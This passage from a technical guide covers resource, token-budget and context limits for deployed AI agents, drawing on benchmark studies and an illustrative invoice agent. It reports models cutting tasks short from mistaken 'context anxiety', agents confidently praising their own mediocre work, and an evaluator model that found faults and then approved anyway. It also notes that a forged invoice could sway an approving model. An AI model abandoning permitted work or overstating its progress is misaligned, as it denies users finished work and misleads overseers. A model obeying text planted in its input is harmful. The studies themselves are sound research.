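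Raising the limits at first prevented accidental kills, mostly in runs that would have failed anyway. Raising them further let the agent use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large packages or running demanding tests. In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some AI models start by installing the standard Python packages for data analysis. If the memory limit is tight, the container runs out of RAM during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in functions, which needs much less RAM.

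A tight limit favours models that first try methods that need few resources, so the size of the machine can change how models compare. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences of less than 3 points unless the resource settings are known to match.

To test whether the effect held on another benchmark, Anthropic ran 227 problems from SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, ten times each at different amounts of RAM. The success rate rose with each increase in RAM and was 1.54 percentage points higher at five times the baseline than at the baseline. Anthropic reports no significance test for this gain. It was smaller than the gain on Terminal-Bench, as one would expect given that SWE-bench tasks need less RAM.

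### Calibrating the floor and the ceiling

For benchmarks, Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed resource allocation and a higher kill threshold, chosen so that scores at the two differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a threshold of three times the allocation met this condition. The aim is to prevent accidental kills without making the tasks easier.

The operator of a deployed agent has no reason to keep tasks hard. If methods that need more memory raise the success rate by 4 points, the operator may be glad to pay for the extra RAM. The better comparison is between a proposed limit and no limit.

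For the invoice agent, the operator could start by running 200 typical batches in containers with 32 GB of memory each (all figures are illustrative). The operator records each run's peak memory use from the operating system's counter, because a monitor that takes a reading every second can miss a short burst. Suppose 95 per cent of runs peak below 2 GB and the heaviest reaches 5 GB. A guaranteed allocation of 2 GB covers ordinary work, and a kill threshold of 6 GB leaves 1 GB above the heaviest run.

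The operator then repeats the batches with thresholds of 2, 4 and 6 GB and compares the number of kills and correct reconciliations with the unlimited runs. The reruns are necessary because logs of finished runs don't show whether an agent, after a kill, would have found a method that uses less memory. If results at 6 GB match the unlimited ones, that threshold is high enough. If they are worse, the operator has to decide whether the extra successes are worth a larger machine.

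The gap between the two settings also saves money. Kubernetes uses containers' guaranteed allocations to determine how many fit on a machine. A machine with 64 GB available can hold 32 invoice agents with 2 GB guaranteed, but only ten with 6 GB. If each agent uses 0.4 GB between bursts, nine of the 32 can reach 6 GB at once, but a tenth would exhaust the machine's memory. This is unlikely if the bursts are short and independent, but quite possible if every agent starts the same script at midnight. When memory runs short, Kubernetes is likely to remove containers that exceed their guaranteed allocation, so agents using less than 2 GB are safer.

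### Terminal-Bench's recalibration

The Terminal-Bench team (2026) found that some of its own resource limits were too low. It repaired 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1, released in May 2026, including eight in which at least one valid approach could not reliably finish within the resources allowed. Buchanan, Linderman and Re report in *Benchmarks as Software* that the repairs raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but barely changed their ranking. The repairs also covered faulty instructions and outdated software, so the resource limits account for only part of the gain.

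Version 3.0 started again with 74 tasks, and similar problems appeared. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), a reviewer explains that agents were failing some tasks because the budget was too small for the work, not because they couldn't do it. Reviewers could see this only by looking at what agents had done across the whole set.

In August 2026, the Terminal-Bench team applied Anthropic's method to time, processor capacity and RAM in version 4.0. They ran the tasks with ample headroom, then chose limits that did not affect the final scores. This is close to what an operator needs, because it compares the limits with ample resources rather than a tight minimum. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Most remaining errors are model refusals and answers that exceed their token limit.

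Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some tasks. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. A time limit that is generous for one model can therefore be too short for another, so an operator who changes models should measure again.

### Time-outs

A time limit on a run includes both the model's response time and the running time of its programs. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview notes that an agent completes fewer steps before a fixed time-out if the service that runs the model is slow. The same limit can therefore be stricter at busy hours. When Anthropic raised the limits to four hours, roughly four times the original, and applied the repairs from version 2.1, Mythos Preview's score rose from 82 to 92.1 per cent. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 68.3 to 75.3 per cent. Anthropic made both changes at once, so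 the results don't show how much the extra time contributed.

A run's duration varies even on one machine. Zheng and colleagues gave an agent the same task three times, and it took 222, 259 and 402 seconds. A five-minute limit would have stopped one of those runs. Starting the container and the harness took 31 to 48 per cent of the total time in their tests, so an operator with a similar set-up should count time towards the limit only once the agent begins work.

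Too little processor capacity can also cause a time-out. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) measured three kinds of agent: one that answered questions from a large local collection of text, one that searched the web, and one that wrote code.

| | Peak RAM for tools | Speed-up from 2 to 8 processor cores | Increase in duration with 12 times as many requests |
|---|---|---|---|
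| Local retrieval | up to 99 GB | 13 times | 13.1 times |
| Web search | about 13 GB | 1.04 times | 1.5 times |
| Coding | 9–156 MB | 1.88 times | 2.4 times |

The figures for speed and duration come from one set of tasks per kind of agent. The low RAM figures for coding are consistent with Zheng and colleagues' peaks of up to 4 GB. Choi and colleagues left out the harness and give one figure per set of tasks, which hides the heaviest cases.

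More cores would prevent many timeouts in retrieval but almost none in web search, which spends most of its time waiting for other computers. Limiting the number of tools that run at once made retrieval 3.2 times faster on average and coding 2.8 times slower. A time limit set while one agent runs on an otherwise idle machine will probably be too short when many agents share that machine. Choi and colleagues replayed recorded model outputs, so their agents couldn't adapt to a slow tool by choosing another.

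A shorter time limit on each command also helps, because the harness can then stop a script that hangs and return an error while the agent still has time to continue.

### From benchmarks to deployed agents

Anthropic's finding that tight limits lower success rates probably applies to other agents that install software or run large programs. The size of the effect, 6 points, is much less likely to generalize. It varied even among Claude models and was far smaller on SWE-bench, and Anthropic did not rigorously test other companies' models.

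Operators also have options that a benchmark rules out. They know roughly what work is coming, so they can install the packages an agent will need before it starts and avoid the kind of crash that occurred in the Bayesian network task. They can also move an unusually large job to a bigger machine. But deployed agents may have to share a machine with other work and handle files far larger than any in the tests.

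None of these studies measured routine office work. An invoice agent that only queries a database and sends emails will probably never come near a RAM limit, so its operator can use a standard container with a generous threshold. If the agent also converts thousands of scanned pages, the scans will determine how much RAM it needs, so the operator should include the largest batches when measuring memory use.

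## Telling the agent its budget and deciding who may extend it

An operator can enforce a cap without telling the agent. The agent then works as though it had unlimited tokens until the harness stops it, possibly in the middle of an invoice. An agent that can see its budget might do the most important work first and save enough tokens to write a report. It might also rush, or abandon work it had ample tokens to finish. Researchers have observed both good and bad effects from telling the agent its budget, and some have found no effect. If the agent runs out, someone has to decide whether it gets more.

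### How a task budget counts down

Anthropic's task budgets show the model an advisory countdown of its remaining tokens throughout a run. In Anthropic's example, an agent has a budget of 100,000 tokens to check a code repository for security problems.

| Request | New tokens | Budget left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 (reasoning and a tool call) | about 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 (tool result) + 4,000 (reasoning and a second tool call) | about 88,200 |
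| 3 | 1,200 (tool result) + 6,000 (final report) | about 81,000 |

Reasoning, tool calls, tool results and answers all count toward the budget, but each token counts only once. The harness sends the user's message three times and the model's first reply twice, and the resent copies don't reduce the budget further. By contrast, Anthropic counts the whole history toward the context window in every request.

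This makes it easy to choose a budget in the wrong unit. The invoice agent processes 9.15 million tokens over 60 steps, but only 300,000 of them are new. If its operator took the larger figure from the usage log, the budget would be about thirty times too large and the countdown would have no influence on the agent. Anthropic suggests recording the new tokens per task in runs without a budget, then setting the initial budget at the 99th percentile. The smallest budget it accepts is 20,000 tokens.

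Because Claude may overrun the countdown, Anthropic recommends pairing it with the enforced ceiling on each response. In the documentation's sample code, the ceiling is 128,000 tokens and the task budget is 64,000, so a single response could use twice the budget for the whole task.

The harness has to enforce the hard cap on a run, and the cap should be higher than the task budget. Suppose the invoice agent has a task budget of 400,000 tokens and the harness stops it at 500,000 new tokens (both figures are illustrative). If the agent overruns the countdown, it still has 100,000 tokens to save its work and report. If the figures were reversed, the harness would stop the agent while the countdown still showed 100,000 tokens left.

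A harness can also extend the budget by accident. If it replaces old messages with its own summary, Anthropic's server has no record of how much of the budget the agent used on them. Unless the harness passes on the remaining budget, the countdown restarts from the full amount.

Task budgets are not available in Claude Code or on some models, including Claude Sonnet 5. Operators can write their own countdown into the prompt, and most published experiments have tested this kind of countdown.

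### What agents do with a running count

A larger allowance doesn't help an agent that leaves most of it unused. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested web research agents with two tools, one for searching and one for opening pages, and limited the calls to each. With 100 calls allowed per tool, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro made only 14 searches per question on average. It often stopped because it had settled on an answer or run out of ideas, and its prompt didn't include the number of searches it had left.

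The researchers' Budget Tracker is a short block of text that the harness adds after every tool result. It lists how many calls to each tool the agent has used and how many remain, with an instruction to make the best use of them. The first prompt also includes advice on using the tools at different levels of remaining budget. The table shows results on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers take persistent searching to find.

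| | Accuracy | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker, 10 calls per tool | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| No tracker, 30 calls per tool | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| No tracker, 100 calls per tool | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| Tracker, 10 calls per tool | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

With the tracker and a limit of 10 calls per tool, the agent matched the accuracy of the plain agent with a limit of 100. It made 40.4 per cent fewer searches, opened 19.9 per cent fewer pages and cost 31.3 per cent less. However, it opened almost twice as many pages and cost 31 per cent more than the plain agent with the same limit of 10. The benefit came from using more of a small allowance. When both agents had a limit of 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points across three models and three sets of questions.

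Liu and colleagues also built a fuller system called BATS. Its agent keeps a checklist of steps and compares each proposed answer with the conditions in the question. It then accepts the answer, investigates further or tries another approach, depending on the result and the remaining budget. BATS scored 24.6 per cent on BrowseComp with 100 calls per tool, 12 points more than the plain agent. The tracker alone added 2 of those points. Planning and checking brought the score to 18.7 per cent, and the rest came from using leftover calls for new attempts after the agent had accepted an answer.

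Some of the tracker's benefit may be unrelated to budgets. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) ran a placebo-controlled experiment in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* A fairly small open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, tried to repair 136 short faulty programs, four times under each condition. At every step it submitted a complete new version and was told only how many hidden tests that version had passed. The cap of 1,532 tokens allowed about two attempts.

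| Condition | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| No cap, nothing said | 73.5% |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% |
| Cap enforced, nothing said | 53.5% |
| Cap enforced, neutral sentence added | 60.7% |
| Cap enforced, budget stated | 57.9% |

The neutral sentence said only that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations. Stating the enforced budget seemed to raise success by 4.4 points compared with saying nothing. It lowered success by 2.8 points compared with the neutral sentence, but that difference could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). Repeating the remaining budget at every step worked no better than repeating an irrelevant line. Enforcing a cap without telling the agent had a much larger effect, lowering success by 20 points but cutting the tokens used per repaired program from 13,720 to 1,179.

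Liu and colleagues compared their tracker with no added text, so the extra text alone might explain part of their gain. But Nabi and colleagues' agent had little to plan, because it had no choice of tools and only enough tokens for a couple of attempts. The budget's unit may matter too. Nabi and colleagues point out that an agent can count its remaining rounds exactly but can't reliably estimate its token use. Six remaining searches are therefore much easier to plan around than 38,000 remaining tokens.

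Larger models made no better use of a token count in Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*. Ramp gave GPT-5.4 a budget of 50,000 tokens to fix each of a set of real software faults, with a live count in the prompt and a warning that the task would fail if the tokens ran out. In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget, and neither success nor spending changed noticeably. Grading the agents on efficiency didn't help either. Ramp then added a tool for requesting more budget, but the agent never used it in over 5,000 steps. Ramp concludes that spending control belongs outside the agent, which suits its business of selling software for controlling company spending.

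Putting a token count in the prompt probably won't make an agent spend less. Showing it how many tool calls remain is more promising, particularly if the agent tends to stop with most of its allowance unused.

### Forecasting what a run still needs

A countdown helps an agent to plan only if it can estimate how much of its budget the rest of the task will use. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability by replaying finished runs. The researchers first let an agent work through each task without a budget and recorded every step. For each step, they then gave the same model the history up to that point, with a summary of what had been used, and asked for lower and upper bounds on how much more it would use. The model could also answer that the task was impossible. Because the researchers knew how each run had ended, they could score every forecast. Asking during the original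 run would have used tokens and so changed the usage the model was trying to forecast.

The study tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four environments. The two small ones were Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and Search-R1, a set of questions that need several searches. The other two were SWE-bench, where the agent fixed software faults, and a simulated warehouse, where it managed money, time and storage space over 24 weeks. Each model ran 64 times on SWE-bench and 128 times in each of the other environments.

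Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at forecasting their remaining cost (r ≈ 0.35). On SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 71.9 per cent of the tasks, but the true remaining cost fell inside the range it predicted only 30.3 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant solved 57.8 per cent, and its ranges were the most accurate, containing the true cost 44.3 per cent of the time.

The errors were mostly optimistic, with forecasts that missed more often too low than too high in all twenty combinations of model and environment. Weaker models tended to be more optimistic. Seeing more of the run changed the forecasts but didn't reliably improve them. Gemini became much better at predicting success on Sokoban as the run progressed, while Qwen became worse on SWE-bench.

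On runs that eventually failed, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. That rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the budget, too late for a warning to save much of it.

Even so, if the harness had stopped each run the first time the model declared the task impossible, it would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model. Overall success would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings are larger than the late alarms might suggest, partly because a single early alarm stops a run, even if the model would have changed its answer a step later. Most of the savings would have come from the warehouse and SWE-bench. The rule would have saved almost nothing on Search-R1, where most runs last only a few steps.

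| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | False alarms on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% of forecasts |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% of forecasts |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% of forecasts |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% of forecasts |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% of forecasts |

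These savings leave out the cost of asking for a forecast at every step. Whether the rule is worthwhile also depends on how many runs fail. Suppose the 100 failures among the illustrative 1,000 invoice runs used 1.8 billion tokens at $0.40 per million. If the largest saving goes with the largest loss of success, and the smallest with the smallest, the rule saves about $11 to $13 for each batch it wrongly abandons, so the operator loses money if a clerk costs $30 per batch. The rule would suit an agent that fails half the time much better.

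### Training agents to keep to a budget

The agents in these experiments had no specific training in managing a budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) at Apple and Oxford tried to teach this skill to two small Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Most of the work used AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps in which the agent carries out requests by writing code. Each task had a randomly chosen budget of steps, tool calls or tokens, and the agent saw its total and remaining budget at every step.

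Prompting alone worked poorly. The untrained models finished only 37 and 19 per cent of tasks within a budget of 36 steps. Ordinary training, which rewards the agent for completing the task regardless of budget, improved success, but the agent still often exceeded its budget. The researchers then compared ten ways of including the budget in the reward. An agent normally earns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Four of the ten rules treat going over budget as follows.

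| Training rule | Reward for a run that exceeds its budget | Average gap to the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run at the budget | The run ends unfinished and earns nothing | 7.6 points |
| No reward | 0, even if the agent completes the task | 3.3 points |
| Fixed penalty | −1, even if the agent completes the task | 6.0 points |
| Two variable penalties | The normal reward, minus up to 0.5 for how often runs at that budget overspend and up to 0.5 for how far this run does | 2.9 points |

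The last column shows how far each rule fell short, on average, of the best rule at each budget, measured in tasks completed within budget. Stopping runs at the budget during training gave the worst result of the four. When the harness cuts a run off, the agent can't learn from the steps it would have taken past the limit, as it can when it goes over budget and gets no reward.

The fixed penalty generally produced the agents that kept to their budgets most often. But under it, an agent does better by failing within the budget than by succeeding just over it, and Lamb and colleagues suggest that this makes agents hesitate near the limit. An operator with a hard cap has little reason to accept that drawback, so the fixed penalty suits cases where no outside software can stop the agent.

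The trained agents changed how many tool calls they made per step, as well as when they stopped. The 9-billion-parameter model made up to 1.9 calls per step when it had ten steps, and 1.5 or 1.6 when it had 32. Agents with ordinary training made about one call per step whatever the budget. The benefits extended to budgets not used in training, unfamiliar apps and a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. However, no rule kept every run within its budget, and the researchers trained a separate version for each kind of budget.

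Lin and colleagues had less success with forecasting. Training raised a small model's accuracy at predicting whether a Sokoban run would succeed from 25.5 to about 90 per cent, but the ranges it predicted for the remaining cost still missed the actual figure more than half the time. Models trained on one task kept only 17 to 36 per cent of their score when tested on another, so an operator can't assume that a forecaster trained on coding tasks will work on invoices.

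### Context anxiety

An agent can also stop far too early. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, calls this problem "context anxiety" in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025). It found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete as if its context window were nearly full, even when it had plenty of room. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

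An instruction at the start of the prompt to keep working wasn't enough, so Cognition repeated it at the end. It also found that the model behaved normally when Cognition turned on the version with a 1-million-token window but used only 200,000 tokens. This misleads the agent about its limit, so the harness has to compact the history at 200,000 tokens without relying on the agent to prepare. Cognition didn't report how often the problem occurred or how much each remedy helped.

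Anthropic saw the same behaviour when it used Sonnet 4.5 for long coding runs. Compaction didn't fix it, so an engineer used context resets, in which a fresh agent starts with an empty context window and a written handover. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't finish early, so the engineer dropped the resets.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured context anxiety with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the largest puzzles, with 12 disks, needed 4,095. Every solution fitted within the models' limits. A panel of language models read the reasoning and marked the failures in which the tested model had given up because it judged the task too long.

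These made up 73.4 per cent of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66.3 per cent for DeepSeek R1, but only 10.7 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. The low figure doesn't contradict Cognition's account, because the test required one long answer instead of many steps and counted these failures only if the model said it lacked room. It would miss a model that took shortcuts without saying so.

Models that showed this anxiety overestimated the tokens their answers needed by about 24 per cent, while the others underestimated by 19 per cent. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that poor estimates contribute to the problem. But they asked for each estimate after the model had finished, so the estimates might equally reflect its decision to give up. Fine-tuning on successful answers without such complaints more than halved the behaviour, which suggests that the models could have solved many of the puzzles they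 refused.

Newer models still react differently as their context window fills up. Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, tested four of them in a harness from Nvidia that displays how full the context is and lets the model compact its own history. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 usually responded to the first warning by giving its final answer, although it could have compacted the history and continued. GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted. Unlike Sonnet 4.5, Opus 5.5 was right about its window, but it may still have cut short work that it had the means to finish.

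Three of the four models also compacted much earlier than necessary unless the prompt told them to wait until the context was 85 per cent full. Without that instruction, Kimi K3 typically began compacting at 29 per cent of a 128,000-token limit instead of 84 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Pro began at 40 per cent of a 256,000-token limit instead of 83 per cent. Opus 5.5 typically began at 16 per cent of a 128,000-token limit without the instruction and hardly ever compacted with it. Early compaction seemed to hurt Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored about 8 points lower at the larger limits than when the harness managed their history. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 showed no comparable loss.

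Devoto and colleagues suggest that training may be responsible, since Kimi K3's makers penalised overly long runs. Lamb and colleagues say their fixed penalty of −1, which seemed to make agents hesitate near the limit, comes from the same model's training. If training is responsible, teaching an agent not to exceed its budget can also teach it to save tokens it could safely use.

A running count of the remaining budget should therefore come with instructions about what to do as it falls. The invoice agent's prompt might tell it to work normally until it has used 85 per cent of its budget, then finish the current invoice and write its report.

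### Who should approve an extension

The agent is poorly placed to approve its own extension. After its coding agent ignored the request tool, Ramp made it choose whether to continue or stop at 50,000 tokens. It chose to continue 97 per cent of the time when approval was the default, and 79 per cent when the prompt presented the options neutrally. This 18-point difference from a change of wording suggests that the choice had little to do with the state of the work. The agent also had no reason to stop, because its instructions were to finish the task.

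Ramp then gave the decision to a second model, which received a summary of the task, the tokens used, the files changed, and the tests and commands run. Approving earned it 1 point if the agent went on to succeed and 0 if it failed, while refusing always earned half a point. The best policy was therefore to approve only when the chance of success exceeded one half. Ramp tested six models on 100 stopped runs, half of which would have succeeded with more tokens, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Some versions of the test added a correct or incorrect recommendation from "a colleague".

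| Approving model | Correct with the summary only | Correct with wrong advice | Correct with right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 6% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 20% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 52% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 34% | 90% |

With only 100 runs, the four scores between 49 and 56 per cent are indistinguishable from guessing. Ramp writes that these four models approved "in almost every case", but its figures imply that they approved between 53 and 59 per cent of the runs. The models seem to have been poor at telling good runs from bad ones.

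When Ramp supplied the true odds for each run, all six models decided correctly every time. Telling them that about half of such runs succeed barely helped. The models could do the arithmetic but couldn't judge the odds from the summary. No operator has perfect odds, but one with a good log can calculate rough ones. An extension is worthwhile if

*p* × *V* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the extra tokens lead to success, *V* is the value of a success and *c* is the expected cost of the extension. The money already spent doesn't enter into it.

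In the illustrative log of 1,000 invoice runs, 50 runs passed 20 million tokens, and 24 of those succeeded before reaching 40 million. Extending a run from 20 to 40 million tokens costs at most $8, and a success saves the $30 cost of using a clerk. The expected benefit is 0.48 × $30, or $14.40, so the operator should approve the extension. Only one of the ten runs that passed 40 million tokens succeeded, and those ten used another 40 million tokens each on average, at a cost of $16 per run. The expected benefit of extending a run past 40 million is therefore $3, so the operator should refuse unless there is strong evidence from the run that it is nearly finished.

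The best evidence is something the harness can count. For the invoice agent, this includes how many invoices it has reconciled since the last check, whether the totals match, and whether it has been repeating the same queries. An agent that has completed 55 of 60 invoices and is still working steadily is much more likely to succeed than the average run that has used as many tokens. The operator also needs to update these odds occasionally, but once a cap stops every expensive run, the log no longer shows which of them would have succeeded. The operator should therefore let a few randomly chosen runs continue past the cap.

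The approver should not see the agent's own opinion of its progress. Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, and that a separate evaluating model was easier to make sceptical. At first, though, even the separate evaluator found real faults and then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway. The engineer had to compare its judgements with his own and revise its instructions several times. Ramp's results with wrong advice suggest that if the approving model reads text from a supplier's invoice, a forged invoice could sway it by including a recommendation to continue.

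For routine cases, a log-based rule in the harness is cheaper than a second model and harder to mislead. It could grant the invoice agent one extension, from 20 to 40 million tokens, if the agent has reconciled new invoices in the last ten steps. Requests for a larger extension should go to the person responsible for the budget, along with the counts and the odds. If that person is unavailable, the harness should save the work and stop. Nobody has compared human approvers with these models on the same runs, so the reason to involve a person is accountability for the money rather than proven accuracy.

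Extensions should also be few and fairly large. Raising one of Anthropic's task budgets in the middle of a run changes the prompt, so the provider can't reuse the cached text that follows the new figure. Late in the invoice agent's run, the operator might then pay full price for up to 300,000 tokens of history. Telling the agent to continue may not be enough. A new message starts a fresh budget, but the earlier history counts against it while it remains in the context, so the agent could begin its extension with almost nothing left.

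## Limiting what the agent can remember

At 5,000 tokens a step, the invoice agent fills a 200,000-token context window at step 40 of 60 (all figures for this agent are illustrative). The harness has to act slightly earlier, because the model's next answer must also fit in the window. A window of 1 million tokens would hold the whole run, but operators who run small models on their own machines have much smaller windows. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (VG and PS, 2026) puts the usual window in such systems at 8,000 to 64,000 tokens.

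### Five ways to shorten a history

The simplest method is truncation, in which the harness cuts off the oldest text. By the end of its run, the invoice agent still sees its recent invoices in full but has lost the first 20 steps, and it can't include those results in its report unless it saved them somewhere. A well-designed harness always keeps the standing instructions and the user's first message.

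The harness can instead clear old tool results but keep the record of what the agent did. Suppose tool results make up 4,000 of the 5,000 tokens in each step, and the harness keeps only the latest five results. The history at step 60 is then 80,000 tokens, and the run never reaches the limit. The agent can still see that it looked up an order and emailed a supplier, but not what the order contained. If it needs those details again, it has to repeat the query, and the order may have changed by then. Clearing selects text by type and age. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Slipstream* that a detail that seemed incidental may become necessary much later.

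Compaction usually leaves the last exchange or two intact and summarises the rest. In VG and PS's tests, it shortened the average conversation from 24,700 tokens to 11,400, including 2,300 for the summary. The harness bases each new summary on the previous one, so a mistake in the first can persist until the end of the run.

Compaction can save a lot of money. Suppose the harness compacts the invoice agent's history to 10,000 tokens whenever it reaches 100,000. With three compactions, the run processes about 3.5 million tokens, including those needed to write the summaries, instead of 9.15 million. The saving is about 60 per cent without a discount for cached text, and about 40 per cent if cached text costs a tenth as much as new text. The 40 per cent figure assumes that the harness adds its request for a summary at the end of the existing history, so that the provider can reuse the cached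 text. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method.

A context reset goes further, because the new agent has only the written handover and can't consult recent exchanges if the handover is unclear. Anthropic's engineer used resets to counter context anxiety, but they also suit natural breaks in the work. The invoice agent could finish one supplier's invoices, save the results in a spreadsheet, and hand over the remaining invoices, the rules and any questions suppliers haven't yet answered.

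The agent can also keep notes in files outside the window, but they help only if it retrieves them when it needs them. Notes that last across sessions can record, for instance, that one supplier always splits its orders into two invoices. They can also carry a mistake, or text the agent copied from a forged invoice, into every later run. The operator should therefore be able to see when the agent wrote each note and what source it used, and to delete the note.

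### Success and consistency with a shorter history

In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (August 2026), Min, Wu and colleagues tested how shrinking the budget for history affects an agent. They used AppWorld, the simulated set of apps that Lamb and colleagues used for training. MiniMax-M3 served as both the agent and the summary writer. The harness followed the compaction procedure of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. Whenever the history exceeded the budget, the harness either replaced it with a summary or cut off the oldest part. The researchers ran each task twice under each condition to separate tasks the agent solved reliably from those it solved only sometimes.

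Average success on 147 development tasks fell as the token budget shrank, and the gap widened between the share of tasks solved in at least one of two attempts and the share solved in both. The effect was larger on tasks that took more steps. Truncation did as well as summaries or slightly better with budgets of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. Summaries did clearly better only at the tightest budget, scoring 72.8 per cent against 42.2 per cent for truncation.

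The researchers then ran 168 separate test tasks with a budget of 4,096 tokens.

| | Average success | Solved in both runs | Solved in only one run | Average success on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85.7% | 77.4% | 16.6% | 75.4% |
| OpenClaw summaries | 71.4% | 59.5% | 23.8% | 60.3% |
| Truncation | 63.7% | 53.0% | 21.4% | 33.3% |

Summaries beat truncation here, although the two performed about equally on the development tasks at nearly the same budget. Truncation still did better on easy tasks, with 92.1 per cent against 87.7. With summaries, almost a quarter of the tasks succeeded in one run and failed in the other (third column), so an operator who tests an agent once before deploying it would have only weak evidence from a success that the agent can do the job.

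How much compaction harms performance also depends heavily on the model. When Kimi-K2.7-Code replaced MiniMax-M3 as agent and summary writer, OpenClaw's summaries reduced Kimi's success rate from 82.7 to 46.1 per cent, well below the 58.3 per cent with truncation. An operator who changes models should therefore retest compaction.

### Losing its place in the task

An agent in AppWorld that forgets an address can ask for it again, because the apps keep their data. Min and colleagues argue that forgetting still does harm because the agent also loses track of how far it has got and what it should do next, which it can't look up. They tested this idea in three ways.

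First, they took runs that had gone through at least one compaction and examined the decision just before the end. They gave the agent a summary of the history, a truncated history or the full history, and sampled ten next actions with each. At a budget of 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the run in 44.6 per cent of samples with the summary, 77.2 per cent with the truncated history and 66.6 per cent with the full one. With the summary, it more often kept working on a finished task or added an answer nobody had asked for.

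The second test measured how strongly recent events influenced the agent's next action. The researchers compared the agent's choices under the full history with its choices under three shortened versions, on a scale where 0 means the same mix of actions and 1 means no overlap. The difference was 0.149 when an old summary preceded the recent steps in their original form, 0.233 when a new summary covered those steps, and 0.289 when the harness left them out. By this measure, summarising the recent steps preserved only about 40 per cent of the influence they had in their original form.

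The third test let the agent continue from 590 compaction points for up to five actions, both with the original recent history and with the summary. With the summary, the apps rejected 0.108 more of the agent's actions per run with an error immediately after compaction. From the second action onward, the agent also repeated more of its earlier tool calls. It seems to have acted on a mistaken idea of the current state, met an error, and then looked up information it had already had.

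These tests don't show whether the summary omitted the relevant facts, distorted the agent's progress or contained the right information in a form the agent failed to use. The budgets were also tiny compared with those of most deployed agents. But the invoice agent could easily make the same kind of mistake. A summary that lists forty invoices with their totals may not make clear that the agent has just emailed the last supplier and should wait for an answer.

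A harness can reduce this risk by keeping the latest steps word for word and keeping its own count of finished work. If each successful reconciliation adds a row to a table, the harness can insert the current table after every compaction, so the agent doesn't depend on a summary to know what it has finished.

### Poor summaries and missing summaries

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the model that writes an agent's summaries. The same agent, running GLM-4.7-Flash, worked on real software faults from SWE-bench Verified while three different models wrote its summaries.

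| Summary writer | Faults fixed | Summaries per run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.5% | 1.01 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (the agent's own model) | 50.5% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.0% | 1.13 |

The agent compacted its history only about once per run, yet the choice of model to write the summary changed its success rate by up to 6.5 points. The study's main evaluations used 200 tasks, so a 6.5-point difference on a sample of that size would be 13 tasks. The researchers report no margin of error for this comparison, so the ranking of the lower two models means little. Even so, an operator can try a better summary model inexpensively, since one call affects every later step.

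Li, Hou and colleagues also trained models on writing summaries and carrying out tasks at the same time, with the same reward for both. The share of software faults that two models solved rose by 5.5 and 6.6 percentage points after training, with compaction in use both before and after. These gains include whatever the models learned about repairing software, so they overstate the improvement due to better summaries.

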